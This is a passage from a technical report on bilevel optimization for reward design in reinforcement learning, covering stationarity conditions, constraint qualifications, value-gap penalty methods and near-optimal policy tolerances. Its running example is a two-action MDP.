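The last three losses belong to designers with other preferences, and each fails the requirement in the row above it. The designer can therefore sometimes improve on a C-stationary point in two different ways.

Ye (2010), in *Necessary optimality conditions for multiobjective bilevel programs*, notes that S-stationarity is equivalent to the classical KKT conditions for the single-level problem. In an MPEC with smooth functions, every local optimum is S-stationary if MPEC-LICQ holds. MPEC-LICQ leaves out the product constraints and requires the gradients of all other constraints that hold with equality to be linearly independent. These include u ≥ 0 wherever u is zero and v ≥ 0 wherever v is zero.

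In a finite MDP where no limit on x is active, MPEC-LICQ comes down to two requirements:

- The policy reaches every state. A positive starting probability for each state guarantees this.
- For any two tied policies with different occupancy measures, some small change in x favors one over the other to first order.

The two-action example meets both requirements, since raising the bonus favors careful work. The second requirement fails if two tied actions have identical features and transition probabilities, because no change in x can break the tie. It also fails if there are more ties than reward parameters. For example, a constant reward in an MDP with 20 states and two actions creates 20 ties, so a reward with five parameters cannot meet the requirement.

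When r_x is linear in x, a weaker guarantee holds even without MPEC-LICQ. Every local optimum is at least M-stationary if x has no other constraints. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (Ye, 2019) gives this result for lower-level problems with a fixed polyhedral set of responses and a gradient that is affine in the variables, and the occupancy-measure program has this form. The guarantee does not cover neural-network rewards, because they are not linear in their parameters.

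### What a solver's answer means

These theorems give the conditions that a true optimum satisfies, but a solver's output may satisfy only a weaker one. *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints arising in nonsmooth optimal control* (2023) notes that iterative methods often converge toward M- or C-stationary points even when better points exist. In its example, MPEC-LICQ holds everywhere, yet the origin is C-stationary with both multipliers equal to −2, and moving along either axis lowers the objective.

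Penalty methods can stop at such points as well. In *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers*, Bai, Zeng and Zhang (2026) study a smoothed version of the value gap for convex lower levels. They prove that, under an MPEC version of MFCQ, limits of approximately stationary points are C-stationary even when the multiplier on the gap grows without bound. They also give an example in which the limit is not M-stationary, so the result cannot be strengthened to M-stationarity for this method. Adding slack variables and a second penalty parameter, however, gives M-stationary limits.

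A more direct test is B-stationarity, which requires that no permitted small move lowers the loss to first order. For one tied pair, checking the two moves separately is enough, but k such pairs can produce 2^k combinations to check. Nurkanović and Leyffer (2025), in *A Globally Convergent Method for Computing B-stationary Points of Mathematical Programs*, certify B-stationarity by solving a linear program with complementarity constraints. They build this test into an algorithm that either reaches a B-stationary point or returns a point where it could not reduce the constraint violation further. A designer with a small tabular MDP can reasonably require this certificate.

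Even this certificate is only local. In the two-action example, the point x = 0, p = 0, where gradient descent got stuck earlier, is B-stationary even though its loss is 1. When a solver reports success, the designer should still compare results from several starting points, including rewards large enough to change the policy.

### When stationary policies pass as optimal

The KKT conditions identify optimal policies in the occupancy-measure program because that program is linear. If the variables are action probabilities or network weights, the return is no longer concave, and a policy can satisfy the conditions without being optimal.

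Suppose careful work takes two steps. The policy starts it with probability p₁ and otherwise takes the shortcut. Once it has started, it finishes with probability p₂, which earns x, and otherwise abandons the work and earns nothing. Without discounting, the return is

0.3(1 − p₁) + x p₁p₂.

At p₁ = p₂ = 0, the derivative of the return is −0.3 with respect to p₁, because starting gives up the shortcut and the policy never finishes. The derivative with respect to p₂ is 0 because the policy never starts. This policy therefore satisfies the KKT conditions at every bonus, even at x = 1, where careful work would return 1 instead of 0.3. Occupancy measures avoid this problem because shifting weight from the shortcut to starting and finishing changes the return at the rate x − 0.3, which is positive at x = 1.

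Economists encountered this difficulty in a form of reward design for people. In the principal-agent problem, an employer chooses a pay schedule and a worker responds with the action that suits the worker best. The usual method replaced the worker's optimization with its first-order condition. James Mirrlees constructed a counterexample, which Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, analyze. The designer minimizes (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², and the lower level chooses y to minimize

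−x e^(−(y+1)²) − e^(−(y−1)²).

This function has one valley near y = 1 and another near y = −1. They are equally deep at x = 1, and for larger x the valley near −1 is deeper. The true optimum is x = 1 and y ≈ 0.957, with a loss of about 1. But the first-order condition also holds at the bottom of the shallower valley, so the first-order problem allows x = 2 and y ≈ 0.89, with an apparent loss of about 0.01. If the designer chose x = 2, the actual response would be y ≈ −0.98 and the loss would be about 3.9. The true optimum is not a stationary point of the first-order problem, so a solver that converges to stationary points cannot be expected to stop there.

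Bai, Yao and colleagues repair the method by restricting the search to one side of the switch. Under the constraints x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, the first-order condition describes the optimal responses correctly, and the true optimum solves the restricted problem. This is difficult in practice because one has to know roughly where the switch is.

The value-gap form excludes false responses, but its optimum may still have no multipliers when the lower level is nonconvex. Ye's 2010 paper gives an example in which the designer minimizes (x − 0.5)² + (y − 2)², with x between 0 and 4, and the lower level minimizes y³ − 3y subject to y ≥ x − 3. The optimum is x = 1 and y = 1, where the designer's loss has derivative 1 in x and −2 in y. The KKT constraints alone cannot balance the x derivative, and the value-gap constraint alone cannot balance the y derivative because the lower-level derivative is zero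 at y = 1. Imposing both sets of constraints supplies the missing multipliers. For value-gap problems more generally, Jane Ye and Daoli Zhu proposed partial calmness, a condition concerning penalties, as a substitute for MFCQ.

Optimizing a neural-network policy usually can't be written as a linear program over its weights, so a designer who requires the gradient with respect to the weights to be zero accepts every stationary point. The resulting set of policies differs from S(x), though it may fairly describe training runs that get stuck.

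### What a fixed policy set prevents

In ordinary reward learning, x changes how much reward a policy receives but not which policies are allowed. This prevents three problems described in the general theory.

The set of permitted pairs (x, π) is closed when r_x is continuous, because a limit of optimal policies is optimal for the limiting reward. The lower-level multipliers can also be kept bounded, because one can always choose V to be the optimal value function, whose size is at most the largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ. The general requirement, which Wang calls the sequentially bounded constraint qualification, is that bounded multipliers can be chosen along any convergent sequence of permitted pairs.

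The KKT form also has no false local solutions in this setting, even if V is not unique. V can fail to be unique when the policy does not reach some state. In the two-step example with x = 0.1, a policy that takes the shortcut is optimal, and the value assigned to the second step can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. But x appears only on the right-hand side of the dual constraints,

V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ] ≥ r_x(s, a),

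and the solutions of a linear program move continuously when only its right-hand sides change. Any better pair near the current one therefore has multipliers near the current V, so a local search in the KKT form can reach it.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* proves that the occupancy measures of stationary policies still form a convex set when states are continuous. But its lower level also contains a learned safety constraint, so the upper level can change which policies are allowed.

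### How learned constraints bring the problems back

Suppose careful work earns 0 and the shortcut earns 0.3, with no bonus. Let q be the probability of the shortcut. The designer now learns a safety cost x between 0 and 1 for the shortcut and requires xq ≤ 0. The designer's loss is 0.5x + q.

For every positive x, the policy has to avoid the shortcut, so q = 0. At x = 0 the constraint has no effect, and q = 1. As x approaches 0, the pairs (x, 0) converge to (0, 0), which is not permitted, so the feasible region is not closed. The loss can get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. Favorable tie-breaking doesn't help, since there are no ties. The multiplier on the constraint is at least 0.3/x, which is 300 at x = 0.001. Wang works through a similar problem with the constraint xy ≤ 0, where the multiplier equals k at x = −1/k.

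A positive safety budget fixes this. If the constraint is xq ≤ 0.1, the policy chooses q = 1 up to x = 0.1 and q = 0.1/x after that. The response is continuous, and the multiplier never needs to exceed 3. The best x is about 0.45, with a loss of about 0.45. The budget works because avoiding the shortcut now satisfies the constraint with slack, so Slater's condition holds, meaning that for each x some response satisfies all the inequalities strictly.

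Dempe and Dutta (2012), in *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program with complementarity constraints?*, show that if the lower level is convex and satisfies Slater's condition for every x, the two-level problem and its KKT form have the same global solutions. Without Slater's condition, the KKT form can have no solution or the wrong one. In one of their examples, the lower level minimizes x²y over y subject to y² ≤ 0. The only possible response is y = 0, but the KKT conditions hold only at x = 0, so the KKT form excludes the designer's best choice, x = 1.

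The same mistake is easy to make in the original two-action example. Suppose a rule forbids the shortcut, and an engineer writes the rule as (1 − p)² ≤ 0. The policy must then always choose careful work, so the best bonus is 0, with a loss of 0. But the square has zero gradient at p = 1, so its multiplier cannot offset any reward for the shortcut. The KKT conditions therefore hold only if careful work is already optimal without the rule, and the solver returns a bonus of 0.3 instead. Writing the rule as 1 − p ≤ 0 avoids the error.

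Slater's condition doesn't guarantee that local solutions agree. Suppose the shortcut again earns 0.3, a fixed rule requires q ≤ 0.5, and a learned rule requires (1 + x)q ≤ 0.5, with x between −0.5 and 0.5. The designer wants to minimize q. At x = 0 both rules limit q to 0.5, and a slightly larger x would lower that limit, so x = 0 is not a local optimum.

The KKT form requires multipliers λ₁ for the fixed rule and λ₂ for the learned one, with

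λ₁ + (1 + x)λ₂ = 0.3.

Suppose the solver arrives at x = 0 with λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0. As long as λ₁ stays positive, complementarity requires q = 0.5. No nearby point in the KKT form has a lower loss, so the solver correctly reports a local optimum, but of the KKT form rather than the original problem. The same happens for every split of the multipliers except λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 0.3, which lets x increase.

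Dempe and Dutta proved that this can happen even when the lower level has a single optimal response for every x. In their example, the response is the point in the overlap of two discs that is closest to a point below them, and x moves the discs. When the discs coincide, infinitely many pairs of multipliers are valid, but only the pair with equal multipliers reveals that x can be improved. A point is a true local optimum if it passes the test for every valid multiplier. If the constraint gradients also keep a constant rank nearby, it is enough to check the extreme multipliers, of which the two-rule example has two.

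Non-unique multipliers also weaken tests for strict local optimality. *Sufficient optimality conditions in bilevel programming* (2019) explains that the designer's loss doesn't depend on the lower-level multipliers, so it can stay constant while they change.

A threshold that removes actions can also leave the feasible region open. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses an upper-level threshold to determine which actions a recommendation policy may take. Its proofs include a fixed rule for choosing among optimal responses, so every threshold has a definite objective value. The rule settles ties, but the objective can still jump when an action leaves the set. Suppose the shortcut has a score of 0.6, earns the most, and stays available as long as its score is at least the threshold. A designer who wants the lowest threshold that excludes the shortcut has no solution,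 because a threshold of 0.6 keeps it, and any higher threshold can be lowered slightly and still exclude it. If actions whose score equals the threshold are removed instead, the solution is 0.6.

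## Replacing the optimality constraint with a penalty

A designer can avoid the constraint that makes MFCQ fail by dropping it and charging for violations instead. The penalized problem is to minimize

F_λ(x, π) = f(x, π) + λ [ V\*(x) − J(x, π) ]

over all permitted rewards and all valid policies. The bracket is the value gap, and the weight λ is the price of each unit of return that the policy gives up. Only simple constraints remain, such as the limits on the bonus, and these usually satisfy the standard regularity conditions. But the policy π in this problem is only the designer's prediction. If λ is too small, the minimizer can pair a reward with a policy that no optimizer would learn from it.

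### How the weight changes the two-action example

In the two-action example, the value gap is p(0.3 − x) when the bonus x is at most 0.3 and (1 − p)(x − 0.3) when x is larger.

For λ below 0.5, F_λ has its minimum at x = 0 and p = 1, where it equals 0.3λ. At λ = 0.4 this is 0.12, which looks better than the true optimum of 0.15. The designer offers no bonus but still assumes careful work, which adds a penalty of 0.12. With no bonus, a real optimizer takes the shortcut, and the actual loss is 1.

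For λ above 0.5, the minimum is the optimistic solution, x = 0.3 and p = 1. If the policy works carefully, cutting the bonus by d from 0.3 saves 0.5d but opens a value gap of d, which adds a larger penalty of λd. Working carefully still only ties with the alternative at this solution, so the designer still has to raise the bonus slightly before training.

The penalty also changes the shape of the designer's objective. Choosing the best p for each bonus leaves a function of x alone:

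- Φ_λ(x) = 0.5x + min(1, λ(0.3 − x)) for x up to 0.3;
- Φ_λ(x) = 0.5x for x from 0.3 upward.

The penalty turns the jump at 0.3 into a ramp of width 1/λ. At λ = 1, the ramp covers every bonus from 0 to 0.3 and slopes down toward 0.3, so gradient descent from x = 0.2 now finds the optimum. At λ = 300, the ramp starts at 0.2967, and descent from 0.2 lowers the bonus to 0, as it did without a penalty. For any λ above 10/3, x = 0 is a local minimum again. A moderate weight therefore makes this problem much easier to solve, but a very large one restores the original difficulty.

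### Exact penalties and partial calmness

A penalty is exact if some finite weight already gives the solution of the constrained problem. Ye and Zhu introduced a condition for this in 1995. Mehlitz, Minchenko and Zemkoho (2020), in *A note on partial calmness for bilevel optimization problems*, restate it as follows. Let (x̄, π̄) be a local solution of the two-level problem. The problem is partially calm there if some number κ satisfies

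f(x, π) ≥ f(x̄, π̄) − κu

for every small u ≥ 0 and every nearby pair (x, π) whose value gap is at most u. In other words, tolerating a small value gap u lowers the designer's loss by at most κu.

Setting u equal to the value gap of (x, π) turns this inequality into F_κ(x, π) ≥ f(x̄, π̄), so (x̄, π̄) is a local minimum of the penalized problem. The argument also works in reverse, so partial calmness is equivalent to the penalty being locally exact. In the two-action example, κ = 0.5 makes the penalty locally exact at the optimum.

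Partial calmness is hard to guarantee. Bai and Ye (2020), in *Directional necessary optimality conditions for bilevel programs*, call it a fairly strong condition and note that the literature offers very few ways to verify it. *Necessary Optimality Conditions for Integrated Learning and Optimization Problem in Contextual Optimization* (2026) describes it as often unattainable or hard to check, but assumes it.

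Bai and Ye also point out that partial calmness is much more likely if the designer keeps the lower level's KKT conditions as constraints and penalizes only the value gap. It then holds generically when there is a single upper-level variable. Partial calmness also holds for the occupancy-measure program, but it doesn't help there, because all the difficulty remains in the complementarity constraints. The KKT conditions of a linear program already guarantee optimality, so the value gap is always zero and the penalty is exact even with λ = 0.

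### When the value gap grows in proportion to the distance

One way to prove exactness is to show that a policy far from optimal always gives up a lot of return. The lower level has a uniformly weak sharp minimum if some α > 0 satisfies

α · dist(π, S(x)) ≤ V\*(x) − J(x, π)

for every reward x and every valid policy π, where dist is the distance to the closest optimal policy.

This implies an exact penalty. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of change in the policy. Take any pair (x, π), and let π̃ be the optimal policy under x that is closest to π. Then

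f(x, π) ≥ f(x, π̃) − L · dist(π, S(x)) ≥ f(x, π̃) − (L/α) [ V\*(x) − J(x, π) ].

The pair (x, π̃) satisfies the original constraint, so f(x, π̃) is at least the optimistic optimum. Moving the last term to the left shows that F_λ is at least that optimum whenever λ ≥ L/α, so the penalized problem cannot have a lower optimal value. For a local solution, Mehlitz and colleagues need the inequality only near that solution, because π̃ is then nearby too.

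The margins from the earlier check give a usable weight. Suppose the best action leads by at least μ in every state that the optimal policy reaches, and f is minus the return under a true reward between 0 and 1. A policy that first departs from the optimal one at step t gives up at least γᵗμ of learned return. The departure changes f by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Any weight above

1 / (μ(1 − γ))

is therefore locally exact. For μ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,000.

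At a tie μ is zero, and the bound is useless. In the two-action example, careful work is the only optimal policy when x is just above 0.3. The distance to it is 1 − p, and the value gap is (1 − p)(x − 0.3). The ratio of the gap to the distance is x − 0.3, which goes to zero as x approaches 0.3, so no fixed α works. The penalty is still exact for every weight above 0.5, so a weak sharp minimum is sufficient but not necessary for exactness.

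The proof does not cover this case because it corrects the policy while holding the reward fixed. At x = 0.29 and p = 1, the only optimal policy is the shortcut, which is as far as possible from careful work. But raising the bonus by 0.01 makes careful work optimal, and the designer loses only 0.005 by raising it.

### Why the theorem for linear problems does not cover reward learning

Ye and Zhu's best-known sufficient condition for partial calmness concerns linear lower levels. Mehlitz and colleagues prove a slightly more general form, in which the lower level minimizes cᵀy subject to A(x) + By ≤ 0. Because c and B are constant, the upper level can only shift the right-hand sides of the constraints. Partial calmness then holds at every local solution.

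In the proof, the distance from y to the nearest optimal response is the optimal value of a linear program. The feasible set of its dual depends on c and B, but not on x or y, and has finitely many corners. The largest multiplier at any of these corners gives one constant M such that the distance is at most M times the value gap. The lower level therefore has a uniform weak sharp minimum.

In reward learning, the lower level maximizes Σ m(s, a) r_x(s, a), so the reward parameters multiply the policy variable. The corners of the dual set then move with x, and the required constant M can grow without limit. In the two-action example, M would have to be at least 1/(x − 0.3).

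The theorem applies when the designer keeps the reward fixed and chooses only a safety budget x. If the policy must satisfy Σ m(s, a) cost(s, a) ≤ x with known costs, x appears only on the right-hand side, so the penalty is exact at every local solution. The theorem does not cover a learned cost for each action, because that cost multiplies m.

Ye and Zhu's original proof dropped a constraint from the dual problem, so it established only the trivial bound that the distance is at most infinity. Their theorem was still correct, but in 2013 Dempe and Zemkoho reused the argument to extend it to all lower levels that are linear in y, including those where x multiplies y. The 2020 note, which Zemkoho co-wrote, shows that this stronger claim is false.

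The first counterexample can be read as a reward design problem. An action earns x², the alternative earns 0, and y is the probability of the action. The designer's loss is y − x, with x at most 2. At x = 0 the actions tie, so y = 0 is allowed and gives a loss of 0. This is a local solution, because at any other small x optimality requires y = 1, which gives a loss near 1. Raising x from 0 to a small t while keeping y = 0 lowers the loss by t but creates a value gap of only t². The penalized loss is then λt² − t, which is negative for every t between 0 and 1/λ, so no finite weight λ makes the penalty exact at this solution. The penalty is exact at the global solution, x = 2 and y = 1.

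The square causes the problem by making the reward almost insensitive to x near the tie. Neural-network rewards can have the same problem, because their derivative with respect to a parameter can also be zero at a tie.

In another counterexample, the reward is linear in the parameters, but the parameters must lie on the curve x₁ = x₂². The lower level chooses y between −1 and 1 to minimize x₁y, and the designer's loss is x₂(y + 1). The loss is 0 whenever y is optimal for the lower level. But at x₂ = −t and y = −1 + t, with t small and positive, the loss is −t² and the value gap is only t³, so again no finite penalty weight keeps the penalized loss from falling below 0.

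Mehlitz and colleagues retain a sufficient condition for lower levels that are linear in y. It has two parts:

- the policy at the solution is a limit of optimal policies along every sequence of rewards that approaches the solution;
- near the solution, every selection from the gradients of the lower-level objective and its active constraints keeps the same rank.

In the two-action example, both parts of the condition fail at the tie, x = 0.3. Careful work is never optimal below this value, and the derivative of the return with respect to p, x − 0.3, is zero only there. Both parts hold at x = 0.5. The condition therefore works inside a region of reward space but not at this boundary, where the solution lies because the bonus has a cost.

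### A kinked loss with no exact weight

Mehlitz and colleagues left open whether partial calmness always holds when the lower-level objective is linear in x for each fixed policy, the set of policies is fixed, and linear inequalities define the permitted x. These conditions cover the two-action example and any finite MDP with a linear reward and simple limits on its parameters.

The following example, which is this report's own calculation, shows that the answer is no if the designer's loss can have kinks. Keep the two actions, but require the bonus to be at least 0.3. Let u = x − 0.3 be the excess bonus and q = 1 − p the probability of the shortcut, and let the loss be

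u + q − 3 · min(u, q).

The policy is optimal only if u or q is zero. The loss is then u + q, so the best permitted pair is u = q = 0, with a loss of 0. The penalty is λuq. If u and q both equal t, the penalized loss is −t + λt², which is lowest at

u = q = 1/(2λ),

where it equals −1/(4λ). Making u and q unequal only raises it. The penalized problem therefore appears to beat the true optimum at every finite weight (for λ below about 0.7, the upper limit on the bonus changes the formula but not this conclusion).

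The error does little harm here. At λ = 100 the chosen bonus is 0.305, and the designer expects the optimizer to take the shortcut 0.5 percent of the time. A real optimizer always works carefully at that bonus, so the actual loss is 0.005. As λ grows, the answer approaches the true one. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) similarly proves that, as the penalty weight goes to infinity, every limit of global minimizers solves its own constrained problem.

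The loss in this example is contrived. If f were twice continuously differentiable, the effect of changing u and q together would differ from the sum of their separate effects by at most a constant times uq. A large enough λ would outweigh that difference, so the penalty would be exact.

### The value penalty and its guarantee

Shen and colleagues use the value gap as a penalty for two-level reinforcement learning and prove a guarantee that needs neither partial calmness nor a sharp minimum. Let C be twice the largest absolute value of f. The designer picks a target δ and sets

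λ ≥ C/δ.

Shen and colleagues prove that any pair that minimizes F_λ to within an error η also minimizes f to within η among all pairs whose value gap is at most some ε, where ε ≤ δ + η/λ.

The proof compares the algorithm's pair, whose value gap is ε, with a pair that satisfies the original constraint. The penalized loss of the algorithm's pair is at most η higher, and the two values of f differ by at most C, so λε is at most C + η. Any other pair with a gap of at most ε has no larger penalty, so its f is lower by at most η.

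The guarantee applies to a relaxed problem that accepts slightly suboptimal policies. In the two-action example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a bonus of 0.29 together with careful work, although a real optimizer would take the shortcut at that bonus. *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level* (2025) makes the same objection to penalty results going back to the 1990s, which typically establish equivalence with a relaxation whose solution may violate the original constraint.

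The rule for λ is also very conservative. The largest loss in the two-action example is 1.5, so C = 3, and δ = 0.01 requires a weight of 300, while the true threshold is 0.5. The proof needs only the difference between the best loss with an optimal policy, 0.15, and the lowest loss of any pair, 0. Using this difference instead of C reduces the weight to 15, which is still 30 times the threshold.

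For local solutions, Shen and colleagues assume that every state has a positive starting probability and that the designer adjusts action probabilities directly. The return then satisfies gradient dominance, which means that the first-order improvement available to a policy is at least a fixed positive multiple of its value gap. This excludes false optima like the one in the previous section's two-step example, where the policy never started careful work, so the return's derivative with respect to the probability of finishing it was zero. If some episodes start at the second step, that derivative is positive. With gradient dominance and a large enough λ, every local solution of the penalized problem is a local solution of the relaxed one. Such a solution can still be bad, as x = 0 and p = 0 is in the two-action example at λ = 300.

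### The Bellman penalty

Shen and colleagues also propose the Bellman penalty, which evaluates one decision at a time. In each state, the policy π chooses the first action and an optimal policy chooses the rest. The penalty is the shortfall from the best first decision, averaged over the starting distribution. It requires a positive temperature τ.

With entropy or KL regularization, this penalty equals τ times the average KL divergence from π to the optimal policy π\*, by the formula in the section on temperature. The value penalty is τ times a sum of the same divergences, but with each state weighted by how often π visits it. In a one-step problem the two penalties are equal.

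The Bellman penalty is strongly convex in the policy, so a penalty of at most ε keeps the squared distance from the optimal policy below a multiple of ε/τ. The weight it needs is

λ ≥ L / √(τδ),

where L again bounds how fast f changes with the policy. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 32 at τ = 0.1 and 100 at τ = 0.01. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 multiplies this weight by 10, compared with 100 for the value penalty. But the bound goes to infinity as the temperature goes to zero, so it says nothing about exactly optimal policies without regularization.

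### The algorithm

For either penalty, Shen and colleagues minimize F_λ with an algorithm called PBRL. It keeps a reward x and a predicted policy π, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a second policy π̂ to be nearly optimal under the current reward.
2. Use π̂ to estimate the gradient of the penalty.
3. Move x and π a small step against the gradient of F_λ, and project them back onto the permitted sets.

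The gradient of the value penalty with respect to x is the expected discounted sum of reward derivatives along π̂, minus the same sum along π. In the two-action example, this gradient is p̂ − p, where p̂ is the probability that π̂ works carefully. At x = 0.2, with a predicted p = 1, π̂ takes the shortcut, so p̂ = 0. The gradient of F_λ with respect to x is then 0.5 − λ, so the algorithm raises the bonus if λ is above 0.5.

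The formula fails at x = 0.3, because p̂ can be anything from 0 to 1 there. Shen and colleagues assume that all optimal policies give the return the same derivative in x, which is false at the solution. The penalized loss has a kink at this point. With p = 1, its slope is 0.5 − λ just below 0.3 and 0.5 just above, so steps of fixed size move the bonus back and forth across the tie. If the search stops at 0.299, training on that bonus produces the shortcut.

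The bound on the number of iterations grows in proportion to the weight λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, so raising λ from 1 to 300 makes the bound at least 300 times as large.

### Why regularization removes exactness

At any positive temperature, the assumption about derivatives holds, but the penalty is generally not exact at any finite weight. Near a regularized optimum, the value gap grows with the square of the distance from the optimal policy. A small change of size t in the predicted policy can therefore lower f in proportion to t while raising the penalty only in proportion to t².

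In the two-action example, the policy that minimizes F_λ for a given bonus x is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + 1/λ − 0.3)/τ)).

This is exactly the policy that would be optimal if the bonus were larger by 1/λ. The designer always expects more careful work than the bonus will produce. At τ = 0.1, the best bonus is 0.589 and the best loss is 0.347. The penalized problem gives these results:

| Weight λ | Bonus chosen | Careful work predicted | Careful work after training | Loss after training |
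|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | more than 99.9% | 50% | 0.650 |
| 10 | 0.542 | 97% | 92% | 0.353 |
| 100 | 0.584 | 95% | 94% | 0.347 |

A penalty weight of 1 is exact at temperature zero, but here it leads to almost twice the best loss. For large λ, the chosen bonus is too low by about 1/(2λ).

*Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) cautions that a stationary point at a fixed penalty weight need not be stationary for the original two-level objective without further conditions. In the first row of the table, for example, the penalized objective has a gradient of zero at x = 0.3, but the true objective has a gradient of 0.5 − 0.25/0.1 = −2, so a larger bonus would improve it.

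### Raising the weight during training

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 use an inexact penalty and increase λ for more accuracy. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) covers strongly convex lower levels, where a λ proportional to 1/ε gives the designer's gradient to within an error of order ε. After minimization over the lower-level variable, the penalized objective stays equally smooth as λ grows, so raising λ does not by itself require smaller steps in x. In the two-action example at temperature zero, by contrast, the ramp gets steeper as λ grows.

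The main drawback is noise. The gradient contains λ times the difference between two estimated quantities, so any error in that difference is multiplied by λ. A sampling error of 0.01 in p̂ − p produces a gradient error of 0.01 at λ = 1 and 3 at λ = 300, which is six times the slope of 0.5 that the designer is trying to measure.

*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) balances the error from an inexact penalty against estimation error. In its bound on the squared gradient, the penalty term is proportional to 1/λ² and the estimation terms are proportional to λ². Setting λ² proportional to 1/ε and using larger batches reduces the squared gradient to order ε with about ε⁻³ samples, apart from the error of the network that estimates action values. The analysis allows continuous states and actions, but it assumes that the penalized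 lower-level problem satisfies a PL inequality, which fails in the two-action example at temperature zero.

*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) gets the same ε⁻³ rate when the lower level is a regularized two-player zero-sum game. The value gap there measures how much the players could gain by each changing strategy while the other's stays fixed.

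Zeng and colleagues try to solve the unregularized problem by raising the penalty weight λ and lowering the temperature τ at the same time. Over k steps, λ grows roughly as k^0.15 and τ falls as k^−0.05. In the limit, when several policies are optimal, the method selects the one whose entropy, averaged over the states it visits, is highest.

Zeng and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point with about ε⁻¹⁰ samples, compared with ε⁻³ at a fixed temperature. Halving the squared gradient would therefore take about 1,000 times as many samples, instead of 8 times as many. They describe the algorithm as the first that provably solves the unregularized problem.

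However, the proof assumes that the Hessian of the return is invertible for every reward, policy and temperature, including zero temperature. Like the similar assumption in PARL, this fails at the tie in the two-action example, so the proof does not cover that case. The assumption also conflicts with the softmax policies in the paper's own analysis, which have a separate score for each action. Adding the same number to all scores in a state does not change the policy, so the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue. Fixing one score per state would remove this conflict, but the assumption would still fail at the tie.

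*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) goes back to differentiating the designer's objective through the optimal policy. Its lower-level problem has an entropy bonus but may still have several optimal parameter settings, so this paper too assumes a rule that selects one.

### Choosing the weight

Tin and Zemkoho (2021) observe in *Exact Penalty Parameter Selection in Bilevel Optimization* that several earlier methods depended on an exact penalty weight, with no special attention to how it was selected. They therefore studied the choice numerically on a standard library of test problems.

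Without regularization, the designer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. If a global minimizer of F_λ has a value gap of zero, it solves the optimistic problem, because every other pair with a zero gap has the same penalty and at least as high a loss. The designer can therefore start with a small weight and double it until the gap is zero. In the two-action example, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 all give a gap of 0.3, and 0.8 gives a gap of zero. A weight of 0.8 is far below 300, and it leaves the ramp wide enough for gradient descent to work from any starting bonus.

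This test depends on a good estimate of V\*(x). If the comparison policy started from the predicted policy and barely trained, it would still work carefully at λ = 0.4 and x = 0, and the measured gap would be close to zero instead of 0.3. The comparison policy should therefore train from a fresh start until its return stops improving.

With regularization, the gap never quite reaches zero, so the designer should raise λ until the chosen reward and the loss after training stop changing. In the example at τ = 0.1, raising λ from 10 to 100 lowers the loss by only 0.006.

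A zero gap also doesn't rule out the degenerate constant reward described earlier. When f depends only on the policy, that reward paired with the designer's favorite policy minimizes F_λ at every penalty weight.

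## Accepting a nearly optimal policy, and when that changes the chosen reward

Training runs stop before the policy is exactly optimal, and numerical solvers satisfy constraints only up to a small error. A designer can allow for both by accepting any policy whose value gap is at most a tolerance ε. This can make the chosen reward safer or much more fragile, depending on which acceptable policy the designer expects to get.

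### Who benefits from the tolerance

In the two-action example with ε = 0.01, careful work is an acceptable policy at a bonus of 0.29. A designer who expects the most favorable acceptable policy therefore chooses that bonus and predicts a loss of 0.145. But an exact optimizer takes the shortcut, and the actual loss is 1.145.

Now suppose the designer expects the least favorable acceptable policy. For a bonus above 0.31, the value gap (1 − p)(x − 0.3) stays within the tolerance as long as the policy takes the shortcut with probability at most ε/(x − 0.3). The worst-case loss is therefore

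0.5x + ε/(x − 0.3).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 0.3 + √(2ε) = 0.441,

and the guaranteed loss is 0.15 + √(2ε) = 0.291. Half of the increase over 0.15 pays for the larger bonus, and the other half allows for a policy that takes the shortcut 7 percent of the time. If the optimizer turns out to be exact, the loss is only 0.221.

| Tolerance ε | Bonus if the designer expects the best case | Predicted loss | Loss after exact optimization | Bonus if the designer expects the worst case | Guaranteed loss |
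|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 0.747 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 1.145 | 0.441 | 0.291 |
| 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.150 | 1.150 | 0.345 | 0.195 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2999 | 0.150 | 1.150 | 0.314 | 0.164 |

Both bonuses approach 0.3 as the tolerance shrinks, but from opposite sides. No tolerance is small enough to make the favorable assumption safe here.

The worst case is much milder if the optimizer can return only deterministic policies, as Banihashem and colleagues assume. At ε = 0.01, a bonus of 0.31 then rules out the shortcut, with a loss of 0.155. The extra loss is ε/2, compared with √(2ε) when randomized policies are allowed.

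Under either assumption, a positive tolerance ε removes the jump in the designer's objective. In a finite MDP, mixing any acceptable policy's occupancy measure with a little of an optimal one gives a policy whose value gap is strictly below ε, so it stays acceptable under all rewards close enough to the current one. A small change in the reward therefore leaves an acceptable policy near each previously acceptable one, and because the value gap is continuous, the change cannot add policies far from the previous set. If f is continuous in the reward parameters and the occupancy measure, both objectives are continuous, so both problems have a solution on a compact set of rewards. Royset notes that earlier stability theory also allowed near-optimal responses for this reason.

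### What an unfinished training run looks like

The worst case over randomized policies may look too cautious, but it describes gradient training quite well. Suppose a softmax policy starts at p = 0.5 and takes gradient steps of size 1. Treating the small steps as continuous motion, the number of steps it needs to reach a given p is

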